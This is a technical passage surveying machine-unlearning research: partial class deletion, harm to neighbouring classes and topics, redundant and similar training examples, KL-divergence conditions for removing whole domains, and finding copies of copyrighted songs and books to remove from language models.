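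After a partial deletion, the right accuracy on the deleted images lies between zero and the original value, which is close to 100%, and it varies between classes. When Dolgova and Stich deleted half of each of five other classes, the retrained models still correctly classified 86.1% of the deleted roads, 79.3% of the apples, 72.7% of the hamsters, 61.1% of the oak trees and 54.9% of the sharks. A method that pushes every class towards the same accuracy would be wrong for most of them.

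A developer can't use the test set to find the target before retraining. If the deleted couches are a random half of the class, the retrained model should recognise about the same share of them as of the test couches, and it did (47.4% and 49.6%). But a model trained on fewer couches is also worse at recognising new ones, and only retraining would show how much worse.

The unlearning method also has to treat very similar images differently. A retrained network classifies nearly all the retained couches correctly, partly because it has memorised individual images. The unlearning method has to keep that memorisation for one half of the class and remove it for the other, although both halves depend on many of the same weights.

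### Related classes, comments and topics

Unlearning can also damage retained examples that share a label with the deleted ones but belong to a different subclass. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories of five classes each, then removed the aquarium fish from the "fish" category. DELETE, a method designed for removing whole classes, kept 98.37% accuracy on the 95 unrelated classes but only 3.57% on the other four kinds of fish. Accuracy averaged over all 99 retained classes was still 94.5%.

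The outcome was similar for photographs of celebrities, which the researchers sorted into four classes by sex and whether the person was smiling. They deleted a subgroup of one class, defined by age and whether the person wore glasses. Gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy on the rest of that class to zero, while accuracy on the other three classes stayed above 97%.

Their text experiment shows how this could harm people. They trained a classifier on data that labeled every sentence about LGBTQ people "normal", then tried to make it unlearn the toxic ones. After unlearning with SalUn, the model called 14% of those toxic sentences normal, down from 85%. But its accuracy on harmless sentences about LGBTQ people fell from 98% to 61%, while its accuracy on all other sentences fell from 92% to 85%.

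Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on unrelated examples constant. It then restores accuracy on the neighbours, using only updates that leave the other two losses almost unchanged. A penalty keeps individual deleted examples from becoming easy again while their average loss stays high. On the fish, this method reached zero accuracy on the deleted class and 98.17% on its neighbours. In the text experiment, the figures were 12% and 89%.

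Aiming for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set makes sense for mislabelled or harmful data. But a model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still classify many of them as fish, because four other kinds of fish remain in the training data. Zero accuracy is therefore unlikely to match retraining.

Language models show similar damage to neighbouring topics. When Wybitul and colleagues trained models to unlearn biology, performance fell more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment than on articles about less related subjects. The unlearning methods protected performance on the less related articles by training on them, but did not train on the neighbouring topics. With one method, the damage to neighbouring topics was about four times as great in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. The other two methods gave weaker or unclear results.

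### A teacher trained on the neighbours

Gradient ascent and random relabelling damage neighbours because they push the deleted examples towards answers that a retrained model wouldn't give. Datamodel matching avoids this by predicting the retrained model's outputs, but it needs many trained networks. Dolgova and Stich estimate those outputs with one small network, in a method they call Local Teacher Distillation:

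1. Average the deleted images' embeddings in the original network.
2. Select the 1,000 retained images whose embeddings are most similar to that average.
3. Train a small network, the teacher, on these images with their true labels.
4. Record the teacher's probabilities for each deleted image, keeping only the three most likely labels.
5. Train the original model on the retain set with true labels, and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities.

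The teacher was trained on the remaining couches and the images most easily confused with them, but not on the deleted couches. It labelled 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, almost the same as the retrained model. After the 50% deletion, the unlearned model scored 53.4% on the deleted couches and 97.4% on the retained ones, with an average gap of 2.4. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

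The choice of neighbours was essential. A random sample of 1,000 retained images would include only about five couches. A teacher trained on such a sample recognised 0.3% of the deleted couches, and the unlearned model then recognised 20.0%, far below the target. Using the neighbours' labels directly, without a teacher, left accuracy on the deleted couches too high, at 67.1%.

Another variant trained the teacher on the original network's embeddings of the retained images instead of on the images themselves. This teacher still recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches. The retrained model recognised fewer than half, so the embeddings must have carried information from the deleted couches.

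The method works less well for larger deletions. With 90% of the couches deleted, accuracy was 75.6% on the retained couches and 11.4% on the deleted ones, both below the retrained model's. Even after the 50% deletion, it recognised only 43.0% of test couches, 6.6 points below the retrained model, which plain random relabelling almost matched.

The method had the lowest average gap on each of the five other classes. When Dolgova and Stich measured the gap on the affected class alone, the method ranked first for three classes and a close second for two. They also tested a vision transformer, deleting 90% of one digit from a set of house-number photographs. AMUN had a lower average gap than the local teacher (3.4 against 9.8), but the local teacher did better on the affected digit.

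Each of these forget sets contained one kind of image, so a single average embedding could represent it. For more varied requests, Dolgova and Stich suggest finding neighbours for each cluster separately, perhaps with several teachers, but they didn't test this.

### When similar examples preserve the deleted one

Similar examples that stay in the training data can also preserve what a deletion request was meant to remove. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built datasets of 500 images, each with three target images and five partly blacked-out copies of each target. They deleted a target, retrained from scratch, and tried to reconstruct training images from the network's weights. The reconstructions were still very similar to the deleted target when its copies remained in the training data, but no longer resembled it when the data had never contained copies.

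Deleting the five copies along with the target solved the problem. On pictures of clothing, this lowered accuracy by 0.5% compared with deleting the target alone. Reconstruction may be much harder for networks trained on more than a few hundred images.

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to unlearn an example, because they define unlearning as removing all of the example's influence, including what it shares with similar examples. Under the usual standard, a model retrained without the example is correct by definition, and it should keep whatever it learned from the remaining copies.

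The two definitions also lead to opposite interpretations of Xu and colleagues' results for language models. They trained the models on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, including 50 targets with 50 paraphrases each, and then unlearned the targets with eight approximate methods. With nearly every method, the models answered the paraphrased questions less accurately than before unlearning, but more accurately than before they had learned the data. Xu and colleagues see this as too little forgetting. If retraining is the standard, some of the decline may instead be damage, because a model retrained without the targets would still have learned from all 50 paraphrases of each one. Xu and colleagues didn't retrain the language models, so the size of that damage is unknown.

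Whether similar examples should also be deleted depends on whose they are. If a dataset contains several edited versions of one person's photograph, a request to delete it should probably cover them all. If the similar records belong to other people who haven't asked for deletion, they should stay, even though some of the deleted record's content can then be recovered from the model.

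## When only part of a topic, author or domain is removed

Someone who asks for particular records to be deleted may want the model to forget something broader. For example, a publisher that wants a model to stop reciting one of its authors may know about the books but not about every quotation and pirated copy. The forget set is then only a sample from the distribution the requester wants removed, and the rest stays in the retain set. Even exact retraining can fail to do what the requester wants, because the model can still learn much of the same material from the data that remains.

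An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives an idea of how strong this redundancy can be. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah and colleagues deleted randomly chosen cats and retrained an image classifier on the rest. They had to delete 80% of the cats to halve the classifier's accuracy on cats. (In the subpopulation model of Cianfarani and Cohen, even one surviving copy prevents any loss.)

### Requests that change almost nothing

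Redundancy also means that some deletions hardly change the model. Li, Ye and Hu (2025), in *FUNU*, give the example of a product recommendation system. Removing Amy's records makes little difference if ten other customers have bought much the same things as her, but removing Bob's matters more if nobody else shops like him.

Their method skips requests like Amy's. It compares each example in the request with the retained examples of the same class, using the original network's embeddings, and skips the example if enough of them are close to it. To set the thresholds for "enough" and "close", Li and colleagues train a second network for a single pass over the data and look at the examples it classifies correctly. A network learns common patterns first, so these examples probably have many close neighbours.

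The method skipped about 56% of the images on average when requests covered 30 to 100 random images. It skipped fewer when the request covered half of one class, because many of an image's nearest neighbours were then in the same request. Li and colleagues call this second test "class removal", although half the class remained. If a request covered the whole class, the method would skip nothing, because it would have no retained examples of that class for comparison. Older ways of finding typical examples compare each one with the full dataset, including the rest of the request, and they skipped about as many in both tests.

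Skipping requests saves computing time when each deletion affects part of a sharded model. With five shards of ten slices each and 10 to 50 random deletions, it cut average unlearning time by 24%. But the skipped examples were not always redundant. On CIFAR-100, the model that kept them classified 55.4% of the randomly requested images correctly, compared with 44.3% for the retrained model, so the skipped images still had a clear influence. On CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller after a request for half a class (75.3% and 70.1%), and there was almost no gap after random requests (79.9% and 79.6%).

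Skipping requests can also cause problems when they arrive one at a time. Suppose Amy and the ten similar customers ask for deletion one after another, and the developer skips the first few requests because the other customers remain. Once all eleven have left, the model still reflects the skipped customers' records, even though the remaining data would not have taught it the same things. To prevent this, the developer would have to recheck every skipped request whenever more data is removed.

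A less drastic option is to unlearn redundant examples less strongly. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, note that a retrained language model will still be able to state where someone was born if a paraphrase of the deleted sentence stays in the training data. Their method therefore applies weaker unlearning to examples that resemble the retained text. But it measures resemblance to the average of all retained embeddings, which one paraphrase among thousands of examples barely changes. The paper tests the method by removing whole fictional authors, so the results don't show how well it handles a paraphrase left behind.

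### Two conditions on the edited data

Allouah and colleagues start from the opposite problem. If a developer wants to remove a whole domain's influence, which of its members should be deleted, and how few are enough? Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted domain, p₂ the distribution of the data to keep, and p the distribution of the training data after the deletions. They require

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ a, and

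KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ b.

The first condition makes the edited data differ enough from the unwanted domain, and the second keeps it close to the wanted data. The developer chooses a and b.

The conditions are easy to calculate for normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, since the KL divergence is then the squared distance between the means, divided by 2σ². Suppose σ = 1, the unwanted domain has mean 0 and the wanted data has mean 0.5. Deleting the whole unwanted domain leaves data with mean 0.5, which gives a = 0.125 and b = 0. To reach a = 0.5, the edited mean would have to be 1.0, beyond the wanted data, and b would rise to 0.125. In general, if K is the divergence between the unwanted and wanted domains, the smallest possible b for any a above K is

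b = (√a − √K)².

Pushing the data further from the unwanted domain than full deletion would therefore always harms the wanted data.

The conditions also bound the log-loss, a standard training loss, of the best predictor for the edited data. Its loss is at most b above the lowest possible on the wanted data and at least a − d above the lowest possible on the unwanted domain, where d is the KL divergence between the unwanted inputs and the edited inputs, ignoring labels. When d is at least a, the second bound doesn't guarantee any increase in loss. For example, if the unwanted photographs show the same animals with the same labels but come from another source, the loss on them need not rise at all.

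### Choosing which examples to delete

The developer can delete members of the unwanted domain at random or delete the most distinctive ones first. The simplest way to do the latter is to calculate the mean of the wanted data and delete the unwanted points furthest from it.

With 1,000 points from each of the two domains above, the combined mean before any deletion is 0.25, and the divergence from the unwanted domain is about 0.031. Deleting all the unwanted points would raise the divergence to 0.125. To reach half that value, the combined mean has to rise to about 0.354, which takes about 590 random deletions on average but only about 130 selective ones. Selective deletion removes mostly the lowest values, which pull the mean down the most. In simulations of this case by Allouah and colleagues, random deletion had to remove 65% of the unwanted points and selective deletion 18%.

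Allouah and colleagues describe the improvement as quadratic. Suppose a share s of the unwanted points stays in the data. After random deletion, these points shift the combined mean away from the wanted mean by an amount proportional to s, and the divergence b grows with the square of that shift, so it is proportional to s². Selective deletion keeps only the unwanted points nearest to the wanted mean. If the two domains are close together and s is small, even the furthest remaining point is at a distance roughly proportional to s from the wanted mean. The shift is then at most proportional to s², and b to s⁴.

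Ignoring constants, if a limit allows 1% of the unwanted points to stay after random deletion, it allows 10% to stay after selective deletion. This is a quadratic improvement in the share that can stay, but the share that must be deleted falls only from 99% to 90%. The advantage also shrinks when the domains are far apart, because every unwanted point is then far from the wanted mean.

The table gives the share of the unwanted data that each approach had to delete to reach the halfway point. For the normal distributions, this is half the divergence that full deletion would give. For the real datasets, it is half the original recall (the share of relevant cases the classifier finds) or accuracy on the unwanted data.

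| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Selective deletion | Fewer deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, means 0.5 apart | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Normal distribution, means 5 apart | 65% | 50% | 23% |
| Profane comments in a toxicity dataset | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% | 38% |

Selective deletion reduced the number of deletions needed most on artificial data. On real data, it needed 15% to 38% fewer deletions and worked best with a score that compared each example with both domains instead of only the wanted one. Accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes stayed around 82%. In the comment data, performance on the remaining data hardly changed until 60% of the profane comments were deleted, then declined, because profane comments help a classifier learn to recognize toxicity.

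Halving accuracy on cats is also a much weaker result than bringing it to zero, as removing the whole class would.

### Selecting text with a classifier

Distances from a mean work less well for text, because language-model embeddings don't follow a simple bell curve. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, train a classifier to tell unwanted text from wanted text and delete the examples that it most confidently calls unwanted. With equal weight on the two domains, the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal

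log(p₁(x) / p₂(x)),

which measures how much more typical a text x is of the unwanted domain than of the wanted one. Mohanty and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of deletions, removing the examples with the highest ratio is best for both of Allouah and colleagues' conditions at once.

They tested this on a collection of newsgroup posts with a language model of about seven billion parameters. The target was to raise the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the unwanted topic halfway to that of a model fine-tuned without the topic. When they fine-tuned a fresh model after deleting part of the topic, reaching the target required deleting 62% of the unwanted posts if they were selected at random and 24% if they were selected by the classifier. With NegGrad+, the figures were 61% and 21%. The gap was smaller with SalUn, at 40% and 36%, perhaps because SalUn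 suppresses the whole topic whichever posts it receives. The test allowed perplexity on the retained text to rise to as much as 5.6 times its original level, so a method could reach the target while making the model considerably worse at predicting that text.

These selection methods only edit the training data, so the developer still has to retrain the model or unlearn the selected examples. Neither step protects the records that stay. If a developer deletes the most distinctive half of the cat photographs, the owner of a photograph in the other half gets no guarantee. Mohanty and colleagues state that their method provides no certificate for individual records.

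### A stricter test of distance

A KL divergence is an average, so it can hide how easily someone could tell two datasets apart. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace it with a test in which a tester sees one example and guesses whether it came from the edited data or the unwanted domain. For each false-alarm rate, the trade-off function gives the share of unwanted examples that the best possible tester would miss.

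The developer sets the standard by choosing a pair of reference distributions, such as two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. If their means are 3 apart, a tester who allows 5% false alarms misses about 9%. For removal, the edited data and the unwanted domain must be at least this easy to tell apart at every false-alarm rate. For preservation, the edited data and the wanted data must be at least as hard to tell apart as a second, closer pair. If that pair's means are 0.1 apart, the tester misses about 94%, compared with 95% for pure guessing.

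Any dataset that meets these conditions also meets the two KL conditions, with a and b equal to the divergences of the reference pairs. Pandey and Kulkarni work out which edited distributions can satisfy the conditions for several families, including normal distributions in any number of dimensions and Poisson distributions, which describe counts. They also show that neither random nor selective deletion can achieve everything that is theoretically possible, although selective deletion comes closer than random deletion for one-dimensional normal distributions that are far apart.

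Their theory assumes that an earlier process has identified samples from both domains. This is reasonable for a labelled spam dataset, but a company that trains a language model on trillions of words has no list of every passage from a particular song.

### Finding every copy of a song

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) studies this missing step with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs from 1970 to 2025 and 50 books. The requester names a work, and the developer has to find the text to give an unlearning method.

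Copies of a text can be scattered across many documents. Five-word sequences found in one training corpus cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The matches come from at least 147 documents, and similar sources include a Python file and a restaurant review that borrows the chorus. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears in seven-word matches in a corpus that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Removing every exact match from the training data may not be enough, since Jha and colleagues cite evidence that models can still complete a text word for word afterwards.

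Jha and colleagues measure recitation by giving a model 100 characters of a work and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.1%. They then request the removal of 50 works that the model can recite, and count how many extractable passages disappear from these works and from all the others.

The table shows averages over three language models for two ways of choosing the forget set. One searches a training corpus by keyword. The other uses all the test passages from the requested works, which is unrealistic but removes the need to search. SimNPO trains the model to treat the forget set as a bad answer, UNDIAL trains it on adjusted versions of its own outputs, and RMU disturbs its internal representation of the text. The last column averages six tests of general ability.

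| Forget set | Unlearning method | Passages lost, requested works | Passages lost, other works | Change in ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
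| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL removed almost everything with the same forget sets, so poor search results do not explain the weak effect of SimNPO in the first row. Even with the right text, every method that suppressed most of the requested works also suppressed most of the others. The general-ability tests would not reveal this, since UNDIAL left the scores almost unchanged on average while the models lost 84% of the extractable passages in works nobody had asked to remove.

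Jha and colleagues suggest that the works share supporting text. The methods may also have taught the models to stop reciting songs and books in general, which would damage related works in the same way that unlearning damages the remaining couches. Jha and colleagues did not retrain any models, but removing 50 works from the training data would hardly make a model forget most of the others.

### Requests that are too narrow or too broad

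A developer who can't find every relevant passage may submit an incomplete forget set, or add extra text, some of which the model never saw. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares these mistakes and finds that an incomplete request leaves memorised text in the model, while adding never-seen text contributes little to forgetting and damages the model's other abilities.

The damage follows from how gradient ascent works. A small step changes the loss on the retained text by an amount proportional to

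⟨g_seen, g_retain⟩ + ⟨g_unseen, g_retain⟩,

where each g is a gradient and the brackets measure how far two gradients point the same way, multiplied by their lengths. In the experiment, the second term was much larger than the first throughout unlearning. One likely reason is that memorised text produces small gradients and unfamiliar text large ones. A retrained model would be no different with or without the never-seen text in the request, so all of the change it causes is damage.

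This is close to a direct comparison of in- and out-of-distribution forget text, but it differs from the one in deletion-capacity theory, where the out-of-distribution records were part of the training data.

### Facts with many connections

Facts within a domain also support one another. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether the connections between facts predict which ones survive unlearning. They tested four language models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, on the Harry Potter books and on United States senators from 2000 to 2010. For each domain, they built a network linking people, places and other items that occur together in the source text. A question scores highly if it mentions many items close to the network's most central ones.

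Before unlearning, the models were more likely to recall facts when the question had a high score, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning methods. WHP, which trains the model to give generic answers in place of the real ones, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, made the correlations negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of domain and model. The models had therefore become less likely to recall the best-connected facts than the others. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly changes the same parameters.

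They also rewrote questions to change their scores without changing what was asked, for example by naming a character instead of using a pronoun. Rewriting low-scoring questions to score higher raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Rewriting high-scoring questions to score lower reduced recall from 74% to 12% after WHP but raised it from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

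The rewriting test supports the pattern less clearly than Shah and colleagues suggest. Before the rewriting, the gradient-ascent models recalled more on the high-scoring questions (37%) than on the low-scoring ones (13%), which is the opposite of a negative correlation. Naming a character may also give the model a hint, and the changes are much larger than the modest correlations would suggest. The study also has no retrained model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the well-connected facts became harder to recall than they should be. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books might still learn the best-known facts from reviews and news articles.
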